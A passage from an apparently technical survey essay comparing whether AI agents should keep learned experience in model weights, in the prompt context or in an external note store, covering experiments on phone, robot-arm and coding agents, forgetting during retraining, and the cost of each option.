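| Locator: where a named element sits on a screen | The position of "City management" in the weather app | 0.39 | 0.10 | +4.9 |
| Lesson: an action that failed, paired with the one that worked | On the answer sheet, press "Submit answer", not the field marked "e.g. Fair" | 0.45 | 0.53 | +1.5 |
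| State fact: what must hold before an action works | The answer must have the required value before "Submit answer" | 0.32 | 0.56 | −4.1 |
| Procedure: three targets in a row | After "City management" and "Shenzhen" comes "e.g. Fair" | 0.05 | 0.66 | −4.2 |

Recurrence and state-conditionality are the two measures from the previous section. An item with high state-conditionality holds only in nearly identical situations. The last column gives the difference in success on new tasks, in percentage points, and is positive when the weights did better.

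For the context version, at each step the program added to the prompt the five notes whose original situations best matched the current one. For the weights version, Wu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on the same items. Both versions then attempted the same new tasks, and a program checked the final state of the phone. The main comparison used models from three families, each with seven or eight billion weights.

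Every kind of item helped whether it was stored in the weights or as notes, but by different amounts. Training on locators raised success by 6.7 points, while serving them as notes raised it by 1.8. Procedures raised it by 5.2 points as notes and 1.0 in the weights. These differences went in the same direction in all three model families, and the pattern held on AndroidWorld, a second test environment with real apps. The result for lessons is the weakest, since the margin of error included zero in half of the comparisons.

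Averaged over the three families, the agents completed 19.2% of MobileGym tasks without any experience, 28.5% with every item in the context and 28.0% with every item in the weights. When Wu and colleagues stored each kind of item where it worked better, the agents completed 33.2%, and with the opposite assignment they completed 24.3%. A comparison of whole systems would have missed this effect, because the all-context and all-weights averages are nearly equal.

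Locators resemble the typist's knowledge of the keyboard. They help the agent carry out an action, and they are the same in every task that uses the screen. Procedures and state facts help the agent choose an action, so their value depends on knowing when they apply. Wu and colleagues tested this by keeping the same notes but retrieving them by the wording of the task instead of the state of the phone. The gain from procedure notes fell from 5.2 points to 1.3, and the gain from state facts fell by 3.4 points. For the coding agent, a note that lists the release steps may therefore help much less than one that also describes what the screen or log looks like when each step is due.

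### A rule for choosing the place

Wu and colleagues turned the two measures into a score,

$$s = 11.29\,r - 5.73\,\kappa_0 - 1.28,$$

where $r$ is recurrence and $\kappa_0$ is state-conditionality. An item goes to the weights if $s$ is positive and to the context if it is negative. Locators score $11.29 \times 0.39 - 5.73 \times 0.10 - 1.28 \approx 2.5$. Procedures score about −4.5. Lessons and state facts fall near the boundary, at about 0.8 and −0.9.

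To test the rule, the researchers fitted it on two model families and predicted the better place for each kind of item in the third. It was right in all 24 cases (four kinds of item, three families, two environments). But each kind of item has nearly the same recurrence and state-conditionality in every family, so the rule has to separate only four clusters of points, which a straight line can usually do. The 24 cases show that the better place doesn't depend much on the model family, but they are weaker evidence that recurrence and state-conditionality are the reason one place is better.

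Wu and colleagues tested the reason more directly by splitting the lessons and the state facts each in half by how often they recurred. The more frequent half did better in the weights, by 2.5 points for lessons and 2.9 for state facts, while the less frequent half did better in the context, by 1.8 and 2.1 points. So recurrence predicted the better place to store items, even among items of the same kind.

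The other test changed how much practice the model got. An item that comes up in many tasks contributes many training examples, so the researchers copied every procedure eight times in the training data. The disadvantage of weights shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8, and in one model family weights were ahead by 1.0. Raising the learning rate tenfold added only about one point. Much of the weights' deficit on procedures therefore seems to come from too little repetition, as the argument from practice implies. Even with the added repetition, weights were not better than notes on average.

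Training also made notes less likely to change what the agent did. In the replay test described earlier, a note changed the agent's next action in 42% of the steps before training. After training, the share was 16% for locators and about the same for lessons, but for procedures it fell only from 33% to 22%. Most of the drop seems to have happened because the notes now repeated what the model could already do. Giving the notes to the trained model added 0.1 points for locators but 3.5 for state facts. This weaker influence becomes a problem when the note is a correction, as in the tests with a changed app.

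The study's procedures are a poor stand-in for a software release. Each is a sequence of three taps, and every test used tasks the agent had not practised. A company that makes the same release every week wants the agent to repeat a familiar task, which is where training the steps into the weights is most likely to help. Wu and colleagues' definition of recurrence also excludes repetition within one kind of task, so the release steps would score low however often the company made a release.

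### A robot arm with and without its notes

In the same month, *Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026) reported a test on a different kind of agent and a larger model. Tu pre-registered the main hypotheses and tests before training any model, so that nobody could choose them to suit the results.

The agent is a simulated robot arm controlled by Gemma-4-31B, a model with 31 billion weights that accepts images as well as text. In each round the model receives a camera image and outputs a target position, and ordinary software moves the arm there. An attempt succeeds if the end of the arm comes within 5 cm of a cube. One version of the agent, the teacher, writes a recap after each attempt. When a new attempt starts, it retrieves the recaps of similar past attempts, each with its opening camera image.

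Tu trained LoRA adapters on the teacher's trajectories and tested each in 100 attempts without notes. An adapter that learned only the teacher's actions succeeded 25 times, and one that also learned the teacher's reasoning and the gist of the retrieved lessons succeeded 26 times. This one-point gain doesn't show that lessons can't be trained into weights, because the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a 10-point gain, the smallest gain Tu had registered as meaningful. Tu therefore withdrew the claim that training had moved the memory into the weights, but did not claim to have refuted it.

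Notes made a much larger difference. A third adapter, trained on the teacher's reasoning and actions but not the lessons, succeeded 15 times without the teacher's notes in its context and 49 times with them, a gain of 34 points. Tu calls this comparison exploratory because the registered one compared the third adapter with notes to the adapter that had learned the lessons, which succeeded 26 times, a difference of 23 points. The 34-point gain starts from the weakest adapter, but notes also raised the other three by 27 to 36 points. The base model with notes and no adapter succeeded 48 times, so the training added no detectable benefit.

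Tu's explanation is that training shifts the agent's average behavior, while context gives it details of the particular case. Suppose the arm starts from three positions that need corrections of 2 cm to the left, 4 cm to the left and 3 cm to the right. The average correction is 1 cm to the left. An agent that learned only this average misses by 1, 3 and 4 cm, while one that reads a note from a similar start can make the correction it needs.

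The arm's first movements fit this account. All four adapters, including the one trained without written reasoning or lessons, shifted their first target by about the same average amount as the teacher with notes. But the adapters' shifts did not follow the correction that each start required. The correlation between shift and required correction was negative for all four adapters (−0.30 to −0.16) and positive with notes (0.29 to 0.49).

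Weights can store more than averages, because a neural network's output depends on its input, and enough training can teach it to respond differently to different situations. Tu used small adapters, fewer than a thousand successful rounds and one pass over the data, and says that more data or a larger adapter might change the result. The notes also included images, while the training text contained only the gist of the lessons, so the images may account for part of the gain.

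On a second task, which required the arm to reach goals set in a harder control space, notes raised success from 14 to 20 out of 100. The 95% interval for the difference is −4.5 to +16.4 points, which includes zero. Tu links the smaller gain to having fewer successful attempts to retrieve. A store of notes can supply the particular case only if it holds a similar one.

### Where training came out ahead

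Alakuijala and colleagues reached a more favourable result for weights with Llama-3.1-70B. They tested agents on ToolQA, which involves answering questions by searching databases, and on OfficeBench, which involves office work with email, calendars and documents. People first wrote hints for each type of task, such as descriptions of the tools and advice on checking results. The first round of training used the context distillation described earlier, with a teacher that saw only the hints for its task. People then wrote a corrective hint for each recurring mistake they found, 32 for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench, and the team trained these into the model over two more rounds.

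| Llama-3.1-70B agent | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All hints in one prompt | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| Only the hints for the present task in the prompt | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| Hints in the weights, after round one | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| Hints and corrections in the weights, after round three | 97.9% | 90.3% |

The main comparison, between the last row and the first, puts weights nine or ten points ahead. Much of that lead comes from irrelevant hints crowding the prompt. When given only the relevant hints, the untrained model did nearly as well as the fully trained one.

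The third row is the cleanest test because the model had learned from the same hints that the teacher read. Training beat the crowded prompt by 3.4 points on ToolQA and 1.5 on OfficeBench, but lost to the short, relevant prompt by five or six points. The later rounds added new information in the form of corrective hints. During training, the teacher read each hint at the steps where it applied, and the copy learned from the teacher's corrected actions. The paper gives no test score for an agent that received the corrective hints at the relevant steps, so we can't conclude from the final scores that weights were the better place for them. The short prompt also had an advantage, since somebody had already sorted its hints by task, and a retriever would sometimes choose the wrong ones.

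The trained skill also carried over unevenly to new databases. In one test, agents trained on two of four ToolQA databases answered questions about the other two. Their average success rose from 50.3% to 76.7% on the Airbnb questions but fell slightly, from 49.4% to 46.1%, on the flight questions. Skills such as loading a table and filtering its rows would help with any database, but flight questions need their own rules for reading flight numbers and working out delays.

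Another result that seems to favour weights comes from *ParamMem* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a separate model to read a problem and write down the mistakes a solver might make. The agent then reads this advice in its prompt, alongside its own reflections on earlier failures. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent, this method scored 82.9% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, against 79.6% for an agent that retrieved records of similar solved problems. On competition mathematics it scored lower, at 68.0% against 73.0%. Combining the two methods gave the best mathematics score, 75.5%.

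The lead on HumanEval is only five or six problems, and the system doesn't cleanly compare weights with text, because the advice model stores the experience in its weights but passes it to the agent as text. The training data for the main result also came from GPT-4o-mini, not from the agent's own work. When Yao and colleagues generated the data with Llama itself, the HumanEval score was 78.1%, slightly below retrieval. On HotpotQA, where questions require several documents, the self-trained version still beat retrieval, by 76.3% to 72.0%.

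### Prompts rewritten from experience

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares training with a method that changes only the prompt. The method, also called GEPA, runs the system on a few tasks and collects the trajectories with any feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. A language model reads these, works out what went wrong and rewrites the instructions. If the new prompt scores better on those tasks, GEPA keeps it and tests it on a larger set. The next round starts from a prompt that has the best score so far on at least one task, so a prompt that solves an unusual problem stays available even if its average score is low.

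The evolved prompts read like written descriptions of a skill. For a system that searches for documents twice, the original instruction only named the input and output fields. The evolved version includes instructions to use the second search to look for what the first one missed and to avoid paraphrasing the question, along with examples.

The comparison used Qwen3-8B and GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts weights according to a score for each attempt. GRPO got 24,000 attempts on each benchmark, and GEPA got between 1,839 and 7,051.

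| Benchmark | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Evolved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions over several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (delegating work without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
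| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The prompts helped most where the system had several parts and the starting instructions didn't explain what each part was for, which a paragraph of text can easily fix. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME, where the difficulty is in doing the mathematics and instructions can help less. This split fits the distinction between knowing what to do and being able to do it, though the six-point lead on AIME-2025 amounts to only about two of its 30 problems.

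Agrawal and colleagues also note that recent work with GRPO often uses up to hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a longer run might have done better. It would also have widened the difference in how much experience the methods used. An agent that makes one release a week will never make 24,000 releases.

Prompts evolved with Qwen also raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Wu and colleagues likewise found that notes helped models other than the one that wrote them, while training on another model's procedures hurt performance.

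### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they stored different things. The hints in Alakuijala and colleagues' experiments describe tools and habits that matter in many tasks, and Wu and colleagues' rule would put such items in the weights. The advice in *ParamMem* is also general, and on mathematics its method helped less than records of similar solved problems. Tu's robot needed a correction for one starting position, which favours retrieval. These results are therefore compatible, although Tu found no benefit from training on lessons and Wu and colleagues found a small one.

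The studies also differ in how strong a version of the losing method they tested. Alakuijala and colleagues put many irrelevant hints in the prompt, and the advantage of storing skills in weights mostly disappeared when the prompt held only relevant ones. Tu trained the weights for one short round. In the phone study, training on eight copies of the same data removed most of the notes' advantage on procedures. The GRPO agents learned from a score for each attempt, while GEPA used feedback on why an attempt had failed. A fair test would compare well-matched notes with repeated training on the same content. The phone study's test with eight copies comes closest, and in it the notes led by less than a point.

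Model size probably matters too. With every hint in one prompt, GPT-4o scored 89.9% on OfficeBench and Llama scored 81.3%. Llama reached 90.3% after all three rounds of training, so the stronger model had less to gain from having the hints in its weights. Similarly, on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues' advice model beat retrieval by six points when the agent was Llama-3.1-8B but lost by nearly four when the agent was an 80-billion-weight Qwen model. Larger models might also learn more from each example, which would favor storing skill in weights, and these experiments can't separate the two effects.

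For the release procedure, the evidence favours a written list of steps, with the state each one requires, that the agent loads for each release. Training is more promising for what the agent does in every session, such as navigating the company's tools. The experiments behind this advice are modest. The papers by Wu, Tu and Yao and their colleagues are preprints, and Wu and colleagues have not yet released their promised code and data. Even their best agents failed about two thirds of the phone tasks, and the robot with its notes missed about half of its reaches. Agents at that level are still learning the basics, so their results may not predict what happens to a much stronger model that already executes most steps well and lacks only knowledge of one company's procedures.

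## How each place forgets

An agent that has learned the release procedure can lose it again. Later training may damage it in the weights, newer notes may push it out of the search results, or a session may end before the agent has saved it. These losses are accidental, unlike the deliberate removal of a bad lesson. Researchers usually describe the problem as a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, traces the study of how new learning disrupts old learning in neural networks to a 1989 paper by McCloskey and Cohen. It adds that agents that adapt through retrieval face the same trade-off outside the weights.

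### Why new training damages old abilities

A model's abilities share weights, and a training step changes whichever weights reduce the error on the current data. Suppose a model computes $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights at 1. Its old task is to answer 2 for the input $(1,1)$, which it does correctly. Its new task is to answer 3 for the input $(1,0)$. The error on the new task depends only on $w_1$, so training on that task alone raises $w_1$ to 3 and leaves $w_2$ at 1. The model now answers 4 on the old task instead of 2.

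More generally, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the new data changes the old loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}.$$

The old loss rises when the two gradients have a negative dot product. Halfway through the example, at $w_1 = 2$, the gradients of the squared errors are $(2,2)$ and $(-2,0)$. Their dot product is $-4$, so the next step raises the old loss by about $4\eta$. The new loss keeps falling, so training looks successful to someone who watches only that number.

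Wu and colleagues measured a loss of this kind in their phone agents. After they trained Qwen3-VL-8B on procedures produced by an agent from another model family, its success rate on new tasks fell by 7.5 points. The untrained model completed 16.7% of tasks in their main experiments, so if that baseline also holds here, training cut its success rate by nearly half. The procedures were still useful as notes, raising success by 3.6 points when the model read them.

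The trouble was that Qwen would have chosen a different action from the other agent in the same state 46% of the time, and training pushed it away from its usual behavior. When it trained on its own procedures instead, it gained 0.9 points. The test used new tasks, so it measures damage to general competence rather than the loss of a particular skill the model had already mastered.

### Four ways to protect the weights

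The two-weight model also shows how the usual remedies differ. For each one, the table gives the weights after training and the model's answers.

| Training | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Old task (should be 2) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New data alone | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| New data with replay | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| New data with a penalty | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Separate adapter, used only for the new task | 1, or 3 with the adapter | 1 | 2 | 3 |

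Replay means mixing old data with new, which periodic fine-tuning already relies on. In the example, it lets training find the one pair of weights that solves both tasks. Dorovatas and colleagues write that replay became the dominant method because it worked best in practice. Pseudo-rehearsal, in which an earlier copy of the model generates substitutes for the old data, can protect only the abilities that the generated text exercises.

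A penalty needs no old examples at training time. Elastic weight consolidation, the best-known version, estimates how important each weight was to the old task and makes important weights expensive to move:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(w) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{*})^2.$$

Here $w_i^{*}$ is the old value of weight $i$ and $F_i$ is its importance. With $F_1 = F_2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, training stops at $w_1 = 2$, and the model misses both answers by 1. The penalty treats each weight separately, so it doesn't account for a lower $w_2$ making up for a higher $w_1$. As tasks accumulate, more weights become important and new tasks become harder to learn.

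Separate adapters avoid the conflict by leaving the base model unchanged, but the program has to attach the right adapter to each request, and a request may need what two of them contain. An adapter doesn't protect against the conflict while it is attached, or if every new lesson goes into the same one. Wu and colleagues' 7.5-point loss came from a LoRA adapter merged into the model. *Agent-Dice* (2026) describes a method meant to keep the benefits of sharing, which fuses the updates from several tasks by separating knowledge the tasks share from knowledge that conflicts. It reports strong results for agents that operate screens and tools.

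Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2025, changes only a few parameters for each fact. The model has a large table of memory entries and uses a small number of them on any call. Training updates the entries that the new fact activates strongly and that ordinary text seldom uses. Suppose the table has a million entries, an old ability depends on 1,000 of them, and a new fact changes 500. If the entries were chosen at random, the expected overlap would be $1{,}000 \times 500 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.5$ entries. But related facts tend to use the same entries, so the old and new staging addresses would probably share some. Dorovatas and colleagues still count sparse updating among the methods prone to catastrophic forgetting.

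### What happens when training repeats

A method can work for one round of training and fail after several. *Rethinking Continual Experience Internalization for Self-Evolving LLM Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with Qwen models of four and eight billion weights that answer questions by searching the web. In each round the agent attempts tasks, and a language model turns the trajectories into written experience. A teacher that can read this experience then trains a copy that cannot, as in the context distillation described earlier. The trained copy becomes the agent for the next round.

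In the usual method, the student acts and the teacher corrects it step by step. Performance rose in the first round and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues examined three parts of the method to find the cause.

They first compared detailed experience with general principles. Training on detailed experience helped at first, but after further rounds the model did worse than it had before any training. In a sample of the detailed items, 74.4% contained web addresses or site names, and 93.9% contained strings specific to one question. Principles, such as a rule for when to check a second source, kept helping for longer. The coding agent should therefore benefit for longer from training on "check the configuration file before connecting" than from training on the address itself.

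They also varied when the teacher saw the experience. If the teacher read the same fixed set of notes throughout a task, by the third round the model it trained answered without any tool calls in 63.82% of cases. This never happened when a selector gave the teacher only the notes relevant to each step. The model trained with fixed notes also became worse at using written experience, which damaged the next round because that model was supposed to be the next teacher.

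In their last change, Chen and colleagues had the teacher, rather than the student, carry out whole tasks during training and kept only the successful runs. A student acting without notes can wander into a hopeless search, where the teacher can only correct individual steps. After one update on its own runs, the student took 21.9 turns per task, compared with 2.5 for the base model and 4.5 for the teacher. Combined with principles and step-by-step selection, the change preserved the four-billion-weight model's gains across successive rounds.

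So repeated training into weights doesn't have to collapse, but the evidence for this covers only small models, web research and a few rounds. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4, wrote and selected the experience by default and also generated teacher trajectories, so the agent was not improving entirely on its own. Chen and colleagues warn that a more stable method would reinforce wrong or unsafe experience just as reliably.

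### A store that keeps everything

Adding a note to a file leaves the other notes intact, but the agent can still lose the use of an old note because only a few entries fit into the context. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that external memory moves the forgetting problem from parameter updates to retrieval, where old and new experiences compete. They ran agents through sequences of tasks in two simulated environments, ALFWorld and BabyAI, and found that a memory design that helps a lot with new tasks can also cause severe forgetting of old ones.

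As its file of notes grows, an agent can in effect forget a note that the file still contains, because irrelevant notes push it out of the search results. Suppose a search returns the ten best matches, and each irrelevant note has a 0.5% chance of scoring above the right one. With 500 notes, about 2.5 score higher on average, and the right note almost always makes the top ten. With 2,000 notes, the average is 10, and the right note makes the top ten about 46% of the time. With 4,000 notes, it does so about 0.5% of the time.

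Restricting the search is one remedy. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a code-repair agent whose instructions from one family of tasks hurt its work on others. Storing and retrieving instructions by family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 without changing the instructions. In a second experiment, with 27 randomly ordered task streams, the family-based memory beat one shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so sharing one memory was slightly worse than never updating it.

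Task order also matters. *LifeMem* (2026) reports a score of 44.13 for GPT-4o-mini when similar tasks came together and 39.63 when they came in random order. Waiting for five trajectories from the same kind of task before consolidating them into memory together recovered about 45% of the difference for GPT-4o-mini and about 65% for a DeepSeek model.

An external store can also hold notes that are no longer true. When the staging database moves, the old address stays in the store unless somebody finds and replaces it. A search by meaning scores the old and new entries about equally, so it may return only the old one, in which case a date on the new one doesn't help. Outdated procedures are harder to notice. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out that a stored procedure can fit the kind of task exactly but depend on an assumption that no longer holds. *Continual Learning Bench*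 (2026) includes a database migration that makes earlier knowledge wrong, and reports that leading models tended to keep wrong beliefs they had formed early.

Memory can even make an agent fail tasks it could already do. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tests coding agents on the histories of real software projects. Agents with five different memory systems attempted 76 tasks that an agent without memory had solved in all three of its attempts. A review of the failed trajectories found 115 in which memory had visibly shaped the wrong decision. If each system also had three attempts per task, that is about one attempt in ten. Some agents reused an old solution whose assumptions didn't fit, and others changed more code than the task needed. The least common failure was continuing to follow a remembered edit despite new evidence against it. Agents made these mistakes even when they found the right files,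 because they tended to treat the memory as the answer without checking it against the task.

### Measuring gains against losses

Many tests of agent memory cannot show how much a design gives up in order to learn. Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) built *AGENTCL* to measure this in coding, research and language reasoning. In its controlled streams, earlier tasks produce partial solutions, evidence or workflows that later tasks need. Its naive streams do not guarantee that anything carries over from one task to the next. Shu and colleagues used both kinds of stream to compare memories kept outside the weights. They also built MemProbe, a memory that stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experience.

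The naive streams hardly separated good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled streams showed more clearly which designs could learn. But on the naive streams, and on tasks held out from the stream, memory often gave little benefit and sometimes made the agent worse. A company that chose a design by its controlled-stream results alone could therefore pick one that learns well but interferes with other tasks. It needs both kinds of test, because the harm appears on tasks with nothing to reuse.

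### Losses in the context

The loss at the end of a session is predictable, but summaries lose information at less predictable moments. If a detail has a 90% chance of surviving each compaction, its chance of surviving ten is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. The agent gets no sign that something is missing, because a summary without step four of the release reads as smoothly as one with it.

### Finding out what is gone

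Forgetting in the weights is harder to notice because training on new material can damage unrelated abilities. When Chen and colleagues trained agents to use experience, some of the agents stopped searching. Training a coding agent on release logs could similarly weaken its debugging or its habit of refusing dangerous requests, and no file would record the change.

The standard test trains a model on a sequence of tasks and, as *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes it, evaluates the model on every task seen so far. If $a_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ after training round $i$, forgetting of task $j$ after round $T$ is

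$$F_j = \max_{i<T} a_{i,j} - a_{T,j}.$$

If an agent completed 85% of releases after round four and 60% after round ten, its forgetting is 25 percentage points. This comparison covers only the abilities that someone thought to list. *Cortex* (2026) trains the contents of a context into the weights, then tests whether the model keeps the benefit without that context. It also uses questions outside the intended change to check whether the model's other abilities and ways of responding survive. A team should also read trajectories, because a lower score alone wouldn't have revealed that Chen and colleagues' agents had stopped using their tools.

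With a store, the team can rerun a failed task without the memory, or without one entry, and see whether the failure disappears. If the program logs its searches, the team can also see whether the right note was missing, not retrieved or ignored. This makes a failure much easier to trace once somebody notices it, but average scores can hide it here too. If memory fixes twelve tasks out of a hundred and breaks nine, the average rises by three points. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) therefore counts gains and regressions separately, and links every stored lesson to the run it came from so the agent can check whether the lesson applies.

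How an agent handles contradictory information needs to be tested separately. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) provides 56 short episodes for this. Each gives the agent something to remember, introduces interfering or false information, adds ordinary conversation, and then questions the agent. *Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* criticizes the more common practice of testing a finished memory offline, because it hides how the memory changes and loses information over time. Agents in daily use also have to rewrite their notes as a project changes and correct mistakes they made months earlier. *Harness the Memory* acknowledges that its experiments test neither.

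## What each place costs

Replay and repeated testing protect an agent's abilities, but a company pays for them again at every update. To compare what the three places cost, suppose the agent makes $N$ calls that each need a memory of $M$ tokens. The formulas leave out costs that are the same for all three, such as the cost of the current task's text.

If the memory stays in the context, the model reads all of it on every call at the input price $p$:

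$$C_{\text{context}} = N M p.$$

Prompt caching lowers this, because the provider reuses saved activations when a new call begins with the same text as an earlier one. If the first reading costs $p_w$ per token and later ones cost $p_c$, then

$$C_{\text{context}} = M p_w + (N-1)\, M p_c.$$

An external store costs $W$ to write. Each call then pays for $k$ retrieved tokens and a lookup fee $\ell$:

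$$C_{\text{store}} = W + N\,(k p + \ell).$$

For weights, each of $u$ updates requires preparing data ($D$), training ($T$) and testing ($E$). Some providers also charge more to run a tuned model, which adds a fraction $s$ to the cost $B$ of everything else in the call:

$$C_{\text{weights}} = u\,(D + T + E) + N s B.$$

With one update and no surcharge, the weights cost the same however often the agent uses them. An alternative with fixed cost $F$ and cost $g$ per call costs as much as the weights when $F + gN = D + T + E$, so the break-even number of calls is

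$$N^{*} = \frac{D + T + E - F}{g}.$$

$F$ is usually small, so this is roughly the cost of the training job divided by the saving per call.

### A worked example

Thinking Machines is one of the few companies that sell both training and inference for the same current model, through a service that trains adapters. Its *Models & Pricing* lists Inkling 2 Small at $0.30 per million input tokens, $0.03 if cached, and $1 per million output tokens, with no surcharge for using trained weights. Training costs $1.50 per million tokens on samples of up to 64,000 tokens.

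Reading a 200,000-token memory in full costs 6 cents per call, or 0.6 cents from the cache. If a store retrieves 4,000 tokens of notes from it instead, reading them costs 0.12 cents. The full memory also leaves only about 62,000 tokens of the model's 256K window for the task, while the average coding session estimated earlier grew to 103,000.

The cost of storing a memory in the weights depends on how much training data is made from it. Raw text makes poor training data, so the model might instead read the memory 100 times and write 10,000 tokens of questions and answers each time. With caching, that would cost about $1.65. Three training passes over the resulting million tokens would cost $4.50. Testing might cost roughly $14.79, which is what Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit paid to put 500 questions about long conversations to GPT-5-mini. The whole update would then cost about $21, with testing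 making up 70% of it.

| Alternative to weights | Cost per call | Calls before weights are cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Context without caching | 6 cents | 350 |
| Context with caching | 0.6 cents | 3,500 |
| Store, with the company's own search | 0.12 cents | 17,400 |
| Store, with a paid search service | 0.37 cents | 5,600 |

The last row adds a lookup fee of 0.25 cents, the rate for file search in OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list. The fee is twice the cost of having the model read the notes.

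At 154 calls per session, storing experience in the weights becomes cheaper than cached context after about 23 sessions and cheaper than the company's own store after about 113. The second figure assumes that the agent searches the store on every call. If it instead retrieves its notes once per session and leaves them in the context, later calls read them from the cache. The notes then cost about 2 cents per session, and the weights become cheaper only after nearly 1,100 sessions.

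### When caching works

Caching discounts have grown quickly. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025) estimated costs at November 2025 prices, using discounts of 50% for GPT-4o-mini and 75% for GPT-4.1-mini. The discount is 90% for Inkling 2 Small and 95% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol. In the worked example, storing experience in the weights would become cheaper than keeping it in the context after 700 calls with a 50% discount, and after 7,000 calls with a 95% discount.

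*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) tested caching on long agent tasks with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It compared caching the whole context, caching only the developer's instructions, and caching everything except tool results. Costs fell significantly for all four models, but the discount applies only to text that matches an earlier prompt from the beginning. A program that puts newly retrieved notes at the top of the prompt therefore pays full price for everything after them.

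An idle cache also costs money or expires. OpenAI charges 2.50 dollars per million tokens to write a 30-minute cache for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 2 dollars for ordinary input. Google charges by the hour to store caches that developers create explicitly. At the rate in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, storing 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs 90 cents an hour, or 21.60 dollars a day, which is slightly more than the training update in the example. Google also doubles this model's input price for every token in a request that exceeds 200,000 tokens.

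### Store against context

A store becomes cheaper than cached context much sooner than weights do. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) measured this with Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations and searches them by meaning, on 500 conversations averaging about 101,600 tokens each. Extracting the facts with a small model, GPT-5-nano, cost $21.76 in total and used more than three tokens for every token of conversation. Converting the facts into vectors cost less than 4 cents.

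After that, each question cost 0.13 cents when answered from the store and 0.36 cents when answered from the cached conversation. The store became cheaper at the tenth question, or at the ninth in a calculation for a history of 200,000 tokens. With Inkling 2 Small's prices, 4,000 retrieved tokens and the same writing cost (about 9 cents), the store would become cheaper at the seventh call, or at the second if the conversation were not cached.

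These figures don't account for accuracy. On LongMemEval, GPT-5-mini answered 82.4% of the questions correctly with the full conversation and 49.0% with the store. Dividing each cumulative cost by the number of right answers moves the break-even from 10 questions to about 37. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit call this 33-point loss of accuracy modest, which is hard to accept. Their result applies to one simple kind of store. A better one might lose less accuracy but would probably cost more to write.

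### Changing one assumption at a time

**Memory that changes every week.** Updating the weights every week costs 21 dollars, so the agent needs 17,400 calls a week before the weights are cheaper than its external store. Training only on what changed saves little, because the team still has to run the tests. If 5% of the memory changes, preparation and training fall from about 6 dollars to 31 cents, but the update still costs about 15 dollars. Rebuilding the entire store costs about 9 cents.

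The financial case for storing experience in weights is strongest when many people share one memory. A single user who runs one session per working day makes 770 calls a week, and it takes about 23 weeks before one weight update costs less than searching a store. If ten thousand people work at that rate from the same memory, they make 7.7 million calls a week. Reading the memory from the cache would then cost about 46,000 dollars a week and searching a store about 9,000 dollars, while a weekly update of the weights would still cost about 21 dollars. This advantage disappears if each person has a separate memory, because ten thousand updates cost about 209,000 dollars and the cost of each has to be recovered through one person's calls.

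**A new base model every few months.** If the company changes models every four months, it has to train a new adapter each time, and the weights need about 1,000 calls a week to become cheaper than the store before the next change. The company can reuse the prepared questions and answers, but it must repeat the training and testing. A provider can also force a change by retiring a model. Thinking Machines retired 19 models on 12 June 2026 and another in July, and scheduled three more for retirement on 23 October. Customers can no longer train or run the retired models there.

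OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing customers can keep using a tuned model only until OpenAI retires its base model. The older models it still tunes are also expensive to run. Reading 52,000 cached tokens, the average context in the earlier coding estimate, costs about 3.9 cents with a tuned GPT-4.1. Reading those tokens plus a cached memory of 200,000 more costs about 2.5 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol. Here, keeping the memory in a newer model's context costs less than running an older model with the memory in its weights.

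**A surcharge for tuned weights.** Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base price for tuned Gemini 3 models but nothing extra for tuned Gemini 2.5 models. Apart from the memory, an average coding call costs about 0.23 cents, assuming 500 tokens of output. If Thinking Machines added the same 50% surcharge, the call would cost about 0.11 cents more, which is almost all of the 0.12 cents that weights save over a store.

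### Testing again after each update

The example's 14.79 dollars buys a single run of 500 questions. The number of tests a team needs depends on how small a loss it wants to notice. For success rates $p_1$ before an update and $p_2$ after it, a standard estimate of the number of tasks needed per version is

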